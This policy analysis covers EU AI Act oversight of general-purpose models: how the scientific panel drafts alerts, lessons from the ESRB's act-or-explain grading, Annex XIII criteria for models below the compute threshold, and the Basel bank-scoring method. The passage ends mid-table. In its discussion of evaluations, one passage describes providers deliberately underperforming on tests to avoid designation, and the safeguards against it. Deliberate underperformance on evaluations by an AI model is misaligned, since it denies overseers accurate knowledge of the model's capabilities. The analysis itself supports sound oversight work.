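Because the AI Office can close a weak alert without explanation, the panel should give it more than Article 90 requires. For the distilled model in the earlier example, a good alert could follow this outline:

1. The exact version of the model, its release date, how users get access to it, and the provider's contact details.
2. The legal ground, or both grounds if the panel has evidence of a concrete risk.
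3. The suspicion in one or two sentences, including what the model can do, who could be harmed and why the harm could reach EU scale.
4. The evidence, with a source and date for each fact. For test results, the panel should describe the tools and number of attempts the model had, and compare it with one of the most advanced models under the same conditions.
5. Evidence against the suspicion, such as tests in which the model did badly, and the views of members who disagreed.
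6. What the panel doesn't know, and which documents or tests would settle the matter.
7. The measures requested and how urgent they are. If the company plans to release the model's weights next month, this belongs at the top of the alert.
8. The result of the vote, any members excluded because of conflicts of interest, and a summary that the panel could publish.

The sixth item is probably the most useful to the AI Office. Its staff can quickly approve a request for three named test reports and a week of access, whereas a general request to investigate the model leaves them to design the investigation. A specific request also makes inaction easier to notice, because the panel can later check whether the Office asked for those reports.

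A bad alert might rest on a single benchmark score, argue mainly that the model's training compute was close to the threshold, or describe a catastrophe in detail without connecting it to anything the model has been shown to do. Other warning signs are evidence that comes mostly from a competitor, a comparison between models tested under different conditions, and a news report with no analysis added. The panel should also be suspicious of a draft that would apply equally to twenty other models. The concern may well be justified, but the better response is to advise the Commission to change the threshold or the criteria for all models.

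## Making the authority answer a warning: the European Systemic Risk Board

The AI Office can close even a well-drafted alert from the scientific panel without giving reasons. Like the panel, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) cannot regulate anyone, but authorities that receive its recommendations must "act or explain", and the ESRB grades their responses.

### Warnings, recommendations and the duty to reply

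*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) lets the ESRB issue warnings, which identify a significant risk, and recommendations, which also propose action and must include a timeline. Recipients of a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. The ESRB monitors what happens after a warning, but the recipient doesn't have to reply.

The ESRB can address warnings and recommendations to the EU, member states, national and EU supervisors, and the authorities that deal with failing banks, among others. It can also address recommendations about EU legislation to the Commission. The list of addressees includes no private companies.

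The General Board, which takes these decisions, has 37 voting seats. The European Central Bank (ECB) has two and the national central banks normally have 27. The rest belong to the Commission, the three EU supervisory authorities and the chairs of the ESRB's advisory committees. Two-thirds of the voting members, or 25, must normally be present. A warning needs a simple majority of those present, and a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If exactly 25 members attended and all voted, 13 could issue a warning and 17 could adopt a recommendation. The scientific panel needs a majority of all its members, whether present or not, to issue an alert.

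The General Board decides separately whether to publish a warning or recommendation, again by two-thirds of the votes cast. It must tell the Council early enough beforehand for governments to react, and inform the addressees, who have the right to publish their own views in response. Even a confidential warning or recommendation goes to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU supervisory authorities, so the addressee cannot quietly ignore it.

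The addressee of a recommendation must tell Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done in response, and give reasons for any inaction. If the ESRB finds the response inadequate, it informs the addressee, Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU supervisors. When the recommendation is public, Parliament can also invite the ESRB's Chair to present the finding, and the addressee can ask to join the discussion. The ESRB cannot impose a fine or take the recommended measure itself.

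### How the ESRB grades a response

The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024) explains the grading method. At least two assessors examine each country's response, and nobody grades their own authority. They share their provisional findings with the country, which can add information before they decide. Each item in a recommendation receives a score:

score = 3/4 × content + 1/8 × proportionality + 1/8 × reporting.

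Assessors grade action from 1 (fully compliant) to 0 (non-compliant). If a country has not acted, a good explanation earns 1 and a poor one 0. The assessors then combine the item scores into an overall grade. A country is normally fully compliant at 0.90 or above, largely compliant from 0.65 and partially compliant from 0.40.

An accepted explanation therefore counts as much as doing everything the ESRB recommended. This is because "act or explain" lets the addressee choose either option, but it makes the overall grades easy to misread.

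### The housing recommendations

On 22 September 2016 the ESRB adopted warnings about housing markets in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Its main concerns were household debt, house prices and loose lending. It addressed the warnings to the relevant ministers and published them two months later (*European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings*, 2016).

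By 2019 all eight countries had taken further measures, but the ESRB (2019) found that the vulnerabilities persisted in most of them. On 27 June 2019 it adopted recommendations to six of the eight, leaving out Austria and the United Kingdom. It also warned the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway.

On 2 December 2021, the ESRB issued recommendations to Austria and Germany and warnings to Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia. The two recommendations became public on 11 February 2022. Euronews (2022) reported that the ESRB considered the response to its earlier warnings insufficient, and that Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, objected to the proposed limit on mortgages.

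The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) gives the last of three rounds of grades for the six countries that received recommendations in 2019, and the 2024 report gives the first grades for Austria and Germany. The table shows one main measure from each country and how long after the recommendation's adoption it took effect. A loan-to-value limit caps a mortgage as a share of the home's value. Capital buffers and higher risk weights make banks fund their lending with more of their shareholders' money.

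| Country | First warning | Recommendation | Main measure afterwards | Months until it applied | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2016 | June 2019 | Non-binding limits on risky mortgages | 6 | Largely compliant |
| Luxembourg | 2016 | June 2019 | Binding loan-to-value limits | 18 | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | 2016 | June 2019 | Higher risk weights for mortgages | 30 | Largely compliant |
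| Denmark | 2016 | June 2019 | Higher capital buffer | 42 | Partially compliant |
| Finland | 2016 | June 2019 | Non-binding limit on debt payments relative to income | 42 | Fully compliant |
| Sweden | 2016 | June 2019 | Higher capital buffer | 48 | Fully compliant |
| Austria | 2016 | December 2021 | Binding limits on loan size, debt payments and loan length | 8 | Fully compliant |
| Germany | 2019 | December 2021 | Higher capital buffers | 14 | Fully compliant |

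Austria did the most, but it acted almost six years after its first warning. Its limits didn't last long and had expired by the middle of 2025, when the Austrian financial regulator, the FMA (2025), replaced them with supervisory expectations that used the same main figures.

The ESRB gave Germany its top grade even though Germany had not adopted the loan-to-value limit. German authorities argued that average ratios were already falling, from 83% in 2019 to 73% in late 2022, according to data from a single credit broker. The ESRB accepted this explanation but noted that the sample might not represent the market and that public appeals to lenders were unlikely to work as well as a limit.

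In 2021 the ESRB judged Sweden's action on borrower limits partially compliant. In the next round Sweden decided not to tighten the limits and explained why, and the ESRB graded this higher than the earlier action. Sweden's 2% capital buffer was also lower than the 2.5% it had decided on in 2018.

### When the explanation is inadequate

The Danish government monitored the risks as recommended but adopted no new limits on borrowers. Its report was due on 31 October 2022 and at first contained no answer about the limits. The responsible authority blamed the caretaker government that followed the election of 1 November. The ESRB asked again in March 2023 and received nothing more. Denmark replied when given a last opportunity, saying that house prices were falling and that it already had suitable rules.

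The assessors rejected both arguments because prices had fallen only after the period under review, and the rules dated from 2014 to 2018, before the recommendation. Denmark's overall grade fell from largely compliant to partially compliant. The government was also resisting domestic advice from Denmark's Systemic Risk Council (2021), which had recommended restricting interest-only mortgages.

The Dutch government gave a clearer reason for refusing to lower its loan-to-value limit of 100%. Its coalition agreement ruled out a reduction because a lower limit could make it harder for first-time buyers to enter the market. The ESRB considered this reason insufficient, since the measure was meant to protect financial stability and the risks had grown.

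Even so, the Netherlands rose from partially to largely compliant. The refusal scored only 1/8, for reporting on time, while its capital measure scored 1. If the refusal scored the same in the previous round, the average of the two was 0.56. In 2023 the ESRB added a third item, on tax and housing supply, for which the Netherlands also scored 1:

(0.125 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.71.

The overall grade improved although the government's position on the loan limit had not changed. Anyone copying this system should publish the grade for each item and not average them.

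### Whether the advice changed policy

The two reports cover 24 items. Countries acted on 15 of them and complied at least partially, and the ESRB accepted explanations for another five. It gave failing grades to the Dutch refusal and two Danish items, and could not grade one Finnish item because the necessary law did not yet exist. Grades were higher for an earlier recommendation on setting capital buffers, with all addressees fully or largely compliant in the second assessment, according to JD Supra.

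These grades measure compliance, so they are only limited evidence that the recommendation had an effect. The assessors rely mainly on what countries report. They don't estimate what would have happened without the recommendation or compare the recipients with similar countries that received no advice. The pandemic and the 2022 rise in interest rates also affected housing markets during the period.

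Some measures would probably have come without the warnings. The ESRB lists the Dutch reduction of the loan-to-value limit to 100% in 2018 among the steps taken after the 2016 warning, but the Netherlands had been lowering the limit by one percentage point a year since 2012. Belgium designed stricter risk weights after its warning, but its previous measure expired in May 2017 and would have needed replacing anyway.

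The German case is harder to interpret. The financial supervisor, BaFin, announced its higher buffers in January 2022, after the ESRB had adopted its recommendation but before the recommendation became public. Confidential advice may have contributed to the decision, but Scope Ratings' *Germany falls into line on raising macroprudential buffers* (2022) linked it to record increases in house prices and similar moves by other countries.

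The ESRB seems to have judged that warnings alone achieved too little. It later issued recommendations to eight of the 13 countries it had warned in 2016 and 2019. It probably chose the countries with the most stubborn problems, so this doesn't show that recommendations work better than warnings.

The Dutch loan limit offers a more direct comparison. In 2015 the country's Financial Stability Committee recommended lowering it to 90%. The finance ministry didn't do so and had no legal duty to explain why. After the ESRB's recommendation, the government had to give its reasons, and other EU institutions could examine them. The government explained its decision but still didn't lower the limit.

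### Criticisms of the ESRB

Central bankers can hold 29 of the 37 votes, so the ESRB consists largely of institutions whose work it may have to criticise. Thirteen members could block publication even if all 37 voted. But central bankers have the data and staff to identify risks, and they aren't always the ones who need to act. In the Netherlands, the central bank raised the risk weights while the government refused to change the loan limit. A central bank governor may welcome ESRB criticism that puts pressure on a reluctant minister. The rules also bar members from holding a post in a national government or the financial industry.

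Critics can also say the ESRB acts late. It adopted its first general warning, about the EU financial system as a whole, on 22 September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and after the ECB had begun to raise interest rates. No one had to reply, because it was a warning and not a recommendation. The criticism is less convincing for housing, where the first warnings came about six years before the market turned. Most of the delay there came from the countries' responses and from the ESRB's decision to wait more than two years after a warning, and more than five in Austria's case, before making a recommendation.

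The ESRB's lack of binding powers is a more serious weakness. FM Magazine's *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools* noted that the ECB could not impose mortgage limits and had to rely on the ESRB's warnings and recommendations. But a mortgage limit also determines who can buy a home, which is a good reason to leave the decision to national authorities that voters can hold responsible. Under "act or explain", those authorities can decline to follow a recommendation but must justify their decision.

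The ESRB still uses both formal and informal pressure. Its annual report for 2025 includes its recommendation on stablecoins issued jointly by companies inside and outside the EU. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. In a panic, holders outside the EU might try to redeem theirs from the EU issuer's reserves. In December 2026, iefimerida's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026) reported that the ESRB had sounded the alarm about cyberattacks and AI. Nobody has to respond to such an alarm unless it is issued as a recommendation.

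### A duty to reply to AI alerts

The AI Office would be easier to hold to account than the bodies the ESRB addresses, because an AI alert goes to one office that already has the power to investigate. An ESRB recommendation on housing may require action from a central bank, a supervisor, a ministry and a parliament, each of which can blame the others. A duty to reply would not be new to the Commission, since the ESRB can already address recommendations to it.

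Other differences make the transfer harder. The ESRB can compare one country's response with another's, as it did when it judged Denmark's housing reforms limited. There is only one AI Office, so the panel could compare the office's replies only with its earlier ones. Central bank governors have large staffs and secure positions, whereas the panel's scientists work part-time and depend on the Commission for reappointment. The scientists may hesitate to give the AI Office a bad grade. An alert also names a particular company's product, while ESRB housing advice concerns a national market.

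A workable duty would need four parts:

| Element | ESRB recommendations | AI alerts now | Possible rule for AI alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Set in each recommendation | Two weeks to decide whether to investigate, with pauses for missing information | Keep the two weeks, allow one pause, and require a full reply within three months |
| Written reply | Required, with reasons for inaction | No express duty to give reasons when closing an alert | Required, with copies to the AI Board and Parliament |
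| Publication | Case by case, after a separate vote | No express duty | A redacted alert and reply once the investigation ends, or after six months |
| Follow-up | A published compliance grade | None | Separate grades for the action taken and the quality of the explanation |

The deadlines have to be much shorter than in finance. The ESRB could wait until 2023 for a final grade on recommendations from 2019, but in four years an AI company would have replaced its model several times. Even if its investigation was unfinished, the AI Office could reply within three months by saying so and explaining what it had done and when it expected to finish.

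In a useful reply about the distilled model in the earlier example, the AI Office would say which test results it accepted and whether it had obtained the three reports the panel wanted. If it decided not to investigate, it would name the evidence that could change that decision. A reply such as "We take the matter seriously and continue to monitor developments" should receive the lowest grade. Panel members who had not drafted the alert could grade the reply, and Parliament should receive their assessment directly rather than through the AI Office.

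The Commission could begin by voluntarily promising a written reply to every alert. A binding rule would be better, because the duty to reply matters most when the AI Office would prefer not to answer.

Publicity is the main risk for providers. If a small company's customers learn that scientists suspect its model could help hackers, they may leave before anyone has checked the claim. Publication could also show attackers which model to try. The ESRB's practice of informing addressees first and letting them publish a response would help, but a company can still lose its customers before it refutes the warning. The AI Office should therefore be able to withhold the company's name when it finds no serious risk, and technical details for as long as they remain dangerous. Parliament and the AI Board could still receive the full text in confidence.

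If experts knew that the public would later read their suspicions, some might also wait for conclusive evidence, which would defeat the purpose of an early alert. The ESRB partly avoids this by letting a simple majority issue a confidential warning and requiring more votes to publish it. The panel could likewise vote on an alert without deciding whether to publish it. Publishing the alert only with the AI Office's reply would also let readers see how the suspicion turned out.

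A written reply could cause legal trouble for the AI Office. If it wrote in March that the evidence was too weak and then designated the model in June, the provider would quote the March letter in court. To avoid this, officials might write as little as possible. They can reduce the legal risk by stating what they knew on the date of the reply and reserving the right to reconsider. They can also defend a change of mind more easily if they record the new evidence that caused it.

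The extra work should be manageable. If the panel sent six alerts a year and two officials spent a week on each reply, the replies would take 60 working days, or roughly a quarter of one person's year. The larger danger is that the AI Office would get better at explaining its decisions without getting better at investigating, especially if a well-written refusal could earn the top grade. The grades for action and explanation should therefore stay separate.

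## Assessing whether a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact

To decide whether a model below the threshold is equivalent to the most advanced ones, the European Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, set a minimum score or specify how many a model must meet. *Recital 111* provides only for an "overall assessment". Two careful officials could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same facts without either clearly breaking the law.

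### The Annex XIII criteria

The first criterion in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* is the number of parameters. The provider knows this number, and anyone can count the parameters of a model with open weights. However, the annex doesn't specify which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so an official could fairly describe it as very large or quite small depending on which number they used.

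The next criterion is the quality or size of the training data. Size is measured in tokens, and the provider holds the detailed records, but quality has no agreed unit. A model may learn more from a trillion tokens of worked solutions from a stronger model than from several trillion tokens of ordinary web pages, so a dataset with few tokens can still be very good.

The third criterion is training compute, which the Commission can also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of the training. This criterion will rarely support designating a model below the threshold. For a distilled model, a low figure is weak evidence against designation, because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which it was distilled.

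Modalities, the kinds of input and output a model handles, are easier to check, since an official can usually try the public version. The annex refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality but doesn't set any. It mentions biological sequences as an example of a specific input or output, so a general-purpose model that can write DNA sequences deserves a closer look. The number of modalities can be a poor measure of capability, because a model that handles text, images and sound may do all three badly.

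The fifth criterion covers benchmarks (standard tests) and other evaluations of capabilities. It includes how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Providers hold most of the detailed results, but independent researchers can test released models, and the AI Office can run its own tests if it has access.

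Test results will overstate a model's capabilities if it has seen the questions in training, and can understate them if the test is set up poorly. In one comparison of 33 models, DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason at length, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Martino Lena points out that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. No official standard settles such questions. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

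The sixth criterion is reach. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. "Made available" could mean that businesses use the model or only that they can use it. If a cloud service offers a model to 50,000 business customers and 200 try it, the presumption arguably applies. A model with 9,000 business users could serve tens of millions of people through those businesses' products without meeting the presumption's threshold. The presumption also applies only to this criterion, and it is legally doubtful whether impact alone is enough for designation.

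The last criterion, the number of registered end-users, has no threshold. The provider can count its own accounts, but other companies hold the figures for products built on the model. Many accounts may be inactive, and people who run a downloaded copy at home don't register.

Only the fifth criterion directly measures what a model can do, so it should count most in a case about capabilities. Parameters, data and compute can help assessors judge whether a surprising test result is plausible.

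### Combining test results into one score

The Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection of external studies contains methods for measuring capability and reach. They are the authors' proposals, not Commission policy.

A model that does well on one difficult test usually does well on others. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, use this pattern to reduce many results to one number. Their method, principal components analysis, finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models. It works as follows:

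1. Run many models, both weak and strong, on the same tests. The authors used 33 models and four tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-level-5) and short programs (HumanEval).
2. Rescale the results so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Calculate the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models, and treat it as general capability.
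4. Choose a reference model on the borderline of the most advanced group. Its score becomes the cut-off.
5. Apply the same weights to any new model and compare its score with the cut-off.

Let K, S, M and P be a model's results in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The authors' formula is then

score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25.

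They took OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. It scored 0.99, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reached that level.

After rescaling, the four tests contributed almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. A plain average would therefore rank the models in nearly the same order, and the paper includes a simplified version of this kind. Removing any one test also changed the ranking little. An authority that adopted this method should spend more time choosing the tests and the reference model than working on the statistics.

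One proposal is to save money by testing models in stages. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take the science and mathematics tests, and those scoring below 40% in science and 45% in mathematics would also need no further tests. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, such as repairing real software. These percentages are meant as illustrations.

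A provider that wants to avoid designation has a reason to do badly on evaluations. One proposed safeguard is that poor results would damage the provider's reputation. This is only partly convincing, because a company could advertise its best results and submit others obtained with weaker tools. A second proposed safeguard is stronger. If the authority gets substantially better results with the methods the provider says it used, the authority's results should count.

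The main weakness of a single score is that it omits some differences between models. The combination captured 69% of the variation, and a model that is ordinary overall but exceptional at one dangerous task could fall below the cut-off. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a second trigger for such models, based on tests of specific harms such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Models would take these tests if they passed a basic capability screen, showed warning signs in it, or were intended for high-risk uses.

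Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests fairly mature but tests for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. Many safety tests also pose a legal difficulty because they measure what a model tends to do, while Annex XIII refers to evaluations of capabilities. An official can use a worrying tendency as evidence of risk, but should base a finding of equivalent capabilities on what the model is able to do.

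### Counting monthly users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, excluding those who only read an article it generated. Companies that offer a model through an app or a programming interface (API), including those hosting someone else's model, would report each month how many users sent it more than a minimum number of requests. They would count internet addresses for visitors without accounts. The authority would then add up each model's figures across all companies.

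The proposal has two thresholds. A company would report only if its general-purpose models together had enough users, probably thousands, which would likely cover hundreds of companies. A particular model's reach would become a relevant factor at a much higher level, probably millions of users. The proposal leaves the exact numbers open because the necessary data don't exist yet, and suggests collecting reports for several months before setting them. It also leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

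Public substitutes such as download counts and press coverage are much worse, because they can't show how many people in the EU used a model last month. Surveys don't solve this either, because many people know they use ChatGPT but not which model version they are using.

Röttger and colleagues argue that a widely used model can pose risks even if it isn't highly capable. A slight political slant or a recurring error about climate change may barely affect one person, but could shift public opinion when millions ask the same model. Such harm comes from ordinary use, so measures against misuse won't prevent it. They think this harm is less severe than what the most capable models could cause, but that it is "almost certainly" happening already. The mechanism is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than measurements of changed beliefs, so their confidence seems too high.

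Their definition also excludes the setting in which people use a model. For the modest model shared by a phone maker, several banks and a health service, a monthly user count would not show that a hospital would struggle without it. An official assessing that model would need to ask those customers what happens when it fails.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a historical case

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the usual estimate gives

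6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the compute threshold. In the data of Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless scored 1.83, well above GPT-4o's 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta reported training with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored only 0.52. On these four tests, the compute threshold would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

The paper describes its data as a proof of concept with known failures, so an official couldn't designate a model on this score alone. The score would still have been a good reason to look more closely at DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025.

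### A 2026 model through every criterion

An invented model makes a more useful current example than a real one, because providers hold much of the evidence about real models. In this example, the mid-sized company released its distilled model from the earlier examples in autumn 2026 and has no further computation to count. The reference model in the table is the weakest model that the AI Office includes among the most advanced.

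| Criterion | Invented facts | Argument for designation | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion, all active | Small models can match larger ones | Smaller than the reference model |
| Data | 15 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion written by a competitor's larger model | The best data came from a leading model | Nobody has shown how much that data helped |
| Compute | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | The figure omits the competitor's computation | The law doesn't require the company to count it |
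| Modalities | Text and code | Enough for cyberattacks | No images, sound or biological sequences |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | General tests: 71%, against 75% for the reference model. Cybersecurity tests: 80%, against 78%. Can use software tools unattended | Equal in a dangerous area | Behind in general ability |
| Business reach | 4,000 registered EU business users, and a cloud service offers it to 30,000 others | Available to more than 10,000 | Only 4,000 have chosen to use it |
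| Registered end-users | 3 million accounts, with 600,000 people in the EU active each month | Millions of registered users | Well below a million active EU users |

The two assessors agree on every fact but disagree, mainly about whether a model must match the leading models overall or only in one dangerous area. An assessor who relies on a single capability score would probably not look beyond the general tests.

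Neither difference in test results is reliable yet. If the general tests contain 300 questions and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them (its typical chance variation) is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 300 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. The model's deficit of four points could easily be chance. With 150 cybersecurity tasks, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so its lead of two points means even less. The AI Office should run more cybersecurity tasks, with the same tools and time limits for both models, before anyone argues about the result.

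If the model still matches the reference model on those tasks, the case for designation is stronger than the case against it. The Act's definition compares capabilities but doesn't require averaging across all of them. A company can fairly object that almost any model equals the leaders at something, such as writing short poems. Assessors should therefore count only areas in which strong performance could cause large-scale harm, and choose those areas before seeing the results.

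The reach figures add less. The company could argue in court that a cloud service's customers aren't its users, and 600,000 active users is below the millions that Röttger and colleagues have in mind. An official who already has good cybersecurity evidence could cite reach as a reason harm might spread, without relying on the presumption.

### When the leading models improve

A model's position under the Act depends on how it compares with the most advanced models, so it can change even if the model does not. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, higher than GPT-4o, but o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 2.79. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. When the Commission gained the power to designate models the following month, the case for designating DeepSeek-V3 was already weaker.

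The legislators chose a relative standard, under which an older model can leave the class as newer models improve. This is uncomfortable because a model that could help someone attack a hospital in March can still do so in September, even if defenders have improved and criminals have moved on to better models. If the Commission wants to keep older models in the class because of a fixed danger, it should seek a change to the criteria rather than stretch the meaning of "equivalent".

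Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a designated provider can request reassessment after six months, and again six months after an unsuccessful request. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Progress by other companies should qualify as such a reason, since it changes the standard for equivalence. The Commission could still keep the designation if the model had also improved or gained many more users.

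Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, cut-off and instructions every six months. Outdated tests and outdated reference models both make designation too easy. Once the leading models all score close to 100% on a test, a weaker model can catch up with their scores without becoming as capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought this might already be true of HumanEval by May 2025.

A reference model can become outdated during a long investigation. If the AI Office chooses one in January and the Commission decides in October, the provider will point to the models released in between. The Office should therefore repeat the comparison shortly before the decision, using the same rule to choose the reference model.

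### Writing an assessment that others can repeat

The written assessment should be detailed enough for a second team with the same file to reach the same result. It should identify the exact model version, name the reference model and explain why that model is among the most advanced. For each criterion, it should give the fact, its source and date, and whether it counted for designation, against it or not at all. A paragraph on each criterion followed by the words "taking all factors into account" does not provide this detail.

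The test record needs the most detail. It should include the number of questions, the tools and tokens available to each model, the number of attempts, and how the testers treated refusals and unfinished answers. If the record omits how these were treated, a reader might take DeepSeek-R1's low score as a sign of weakness. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices by providers visible without restricting them, and the AI Office could apply the same idea to its own tests.

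The assessment should also state what would have changed the result. For the invented model, it could explain that the Office would have closed the case if the model had scored ten points lower on the cybersecurity tests, and that the number of end-users made no difference. The next provider could then predict how the Office would treat a similar model, and a court could check whether the Office treated it that way.

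The file should list similar models that the Office examined but did not designate, and how each one differed from the model under review. Before the decision, a few officials who haven't worked on the case could assess the file without seeing the company's name. If they reach a different result, the Office should identify the judgment that caused the difference and write a rule for it, which it would then have to apply to the next model as well.

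## Adjusting a numeric score by judgment: the Basel method for global banks

The AI Office has to turn seven unweighted criteria into one decision. Bank supervisors have a similar task, but they start from a score. The Basel Committee's method uses this score to estimate how much a bank's failure would damage the world economy, and supervisors can propose a different result if they think the score is wrong.

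### How the score works

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), chapter SCO40 of its rulebook, sets out 13 indicators in five categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness (links with other financial firms), substitutability (how hard the bank's services would be to replace) and complexity. Each category counts for 20% of the score.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in a global sample and multiplies by 10,000. This gives the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300.

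The table gives a worked example for an invented bank, using the end-2024 totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that firms trade directly with each other, and Level 3 assets are those with no observable market price.

| Category | Indicator | Invented bank (€ billion) | All sampled banks (€ billion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
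| Size | Total exposures | 1,400 | 112,282 | 124.7 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 400 | 26,525 | 150.8 |
| | Liabilities | 300 | 21,778 | 137.8 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms | 140 | 11,305 | 123.8 |
| | Debts to financial firms | 150 | 11,117 | 134.9 |
| | Securities the bank has issued | 230 | 20,204 | 113.8 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients | 2,000 | 227,864 | 87.8 |
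| | Payments | 70,000 | 3,448,906 | 203.0 |
| | Share and bond issues underwritten | 80 | 9,105 | 87.9 |
| | Trading volume | 3,948 | 493,546 | 80.0 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 9,000 | 715,872 | 125.7 |
| | Level 3 assets | 10 | 756 | 132.3 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 50 | 4,445 | 112.5 |

Each category score is the average of its indicators, except that underwriting and trading volume count half as much as custody and payments. The overall score is the average of the five categories:

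(124.7 + 144.3 + 124.2 + 124.9 + 123.5) / 5 ≈ 128.3.

After rounding, the invented bank scores 128, just below the cut-off of 130. Banks scoring from 130 to 229 are in bucket 1 and need additional common equity of 1.0% of their risk-weighted assets. Each higher bucket also spans 100 points, and the requirement rises to 1.5%, 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.5%. If the bank had risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, a score of 130 would require it to hold €5 billion more common equity.

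The bank could reach the cut-off of 130 by adding about €68 billion of total exposures, or only about €1.4 billion of Level 3 assets, because the global total for Level 3 assets is small. A bank this close to the cut-off has a strong reason to shrink temporarily before the year-end figures are due. An earlier Basel Committee consultation, reported by Finadium, proposed using averages over the year to prevent this "window-dressing". The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on the problem on 16 October, along with a new consultation on the scoring method.

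A bank's score also depends on what other banks do. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2024, the sampled banks' total exposures grew by 69%, while the cut-off score stayed at 130. A bank with a constant share of the total would also have grown by 69%, but its size score would not have risen. The AI Act's relative standard has the same weakness.

The formula itself contains some judgment. The Basel Committee found that substitutability affected the scores of dominant payment and custody banks more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. The Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) gives an example of an imaginary bank that scores 837 for substitutability before the cap and 283 overall after it. Without the cap, the bank would score 350 overall, one bucket higher. The cap applies to every bank and anyone can calculate its effect, which makes it easier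 to defend than an adjustment for a single bank.

### Adding a bank to the sample

Only banks in the sample receive a score. The sample contains the 75 largest banks by total exposures and the previous year's G-SIBs. National supervisors can add others by judgment, subject to certain criteria.

This power is useful when a medium-sized bank is unusually important in one business, such as payments. A bank added to the sample has to report the full data to its supervisor and publish its 13 indicators, and the Committee can then score it like any other. Adding the bank doesn't designate it, and if its score is low, it has paid for some reporting but doesn't have to hold additional capital.

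### Who can propose a change

The methodology puts judgment after the calculation:

1. Supervisors collect data and comments on every bank in the sample.
2. The Committee applies the formula and assigns the buckets mechanically.
3. Supervisors propose changes to individual banks' scores. They are mainly the home supervisor, in the country where the bank has its headquarters, and host supervisors in other countries where it operates.
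4. The Committee develops recommendations for the FSB.
5. The FSB and national authorities make the final decisions in consultation with the Committee.

Everyone therefore knows the result from the numeric score before anyone argues for a different one. As the Basel Committee (2025) notes, its decisions have no legal force, so the process depends on national authorities to carry them out.

Four principles limit the proposals. Supervisors should override the score only in exceptional cases, which the Committee expects to be rare. They must consider the global impact of a bank's failure, not how likely the bank is to fail. Their views on the quality of a country's policies or its system for handling failing banks should play no role. Finally, the evidence must be well documented and verifiable.

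To support a proposed adjustment to a bank's score, supervisors can use ancillary indicators, which are data that banks report but the score leaves out, and qualitative information, such as a major restructuring. Each adjustment must make a material difference, for example by changing the bank's capital requirement. A supervisor could not propose raising a score from 150 to 170, because both scores are in the same bucket.

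A home supervisor needs a stronger justification for lowering a bank's requirement than for raising it. Other authorities need a stronger justification for raising it, and they must also take into account the views of the home supervisor and major host supervisors. The Committee's stated reason is that it sets minimum standards. The rule also makes it harder for a home supervisor to protect a national champion, or for a foreign supervisor to burden a competitor of its own banks.

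### What evidence could move the invented bank

The principles exclude some arguments that sound relevant, as the invented bank shows.

| Evidence | Possible effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
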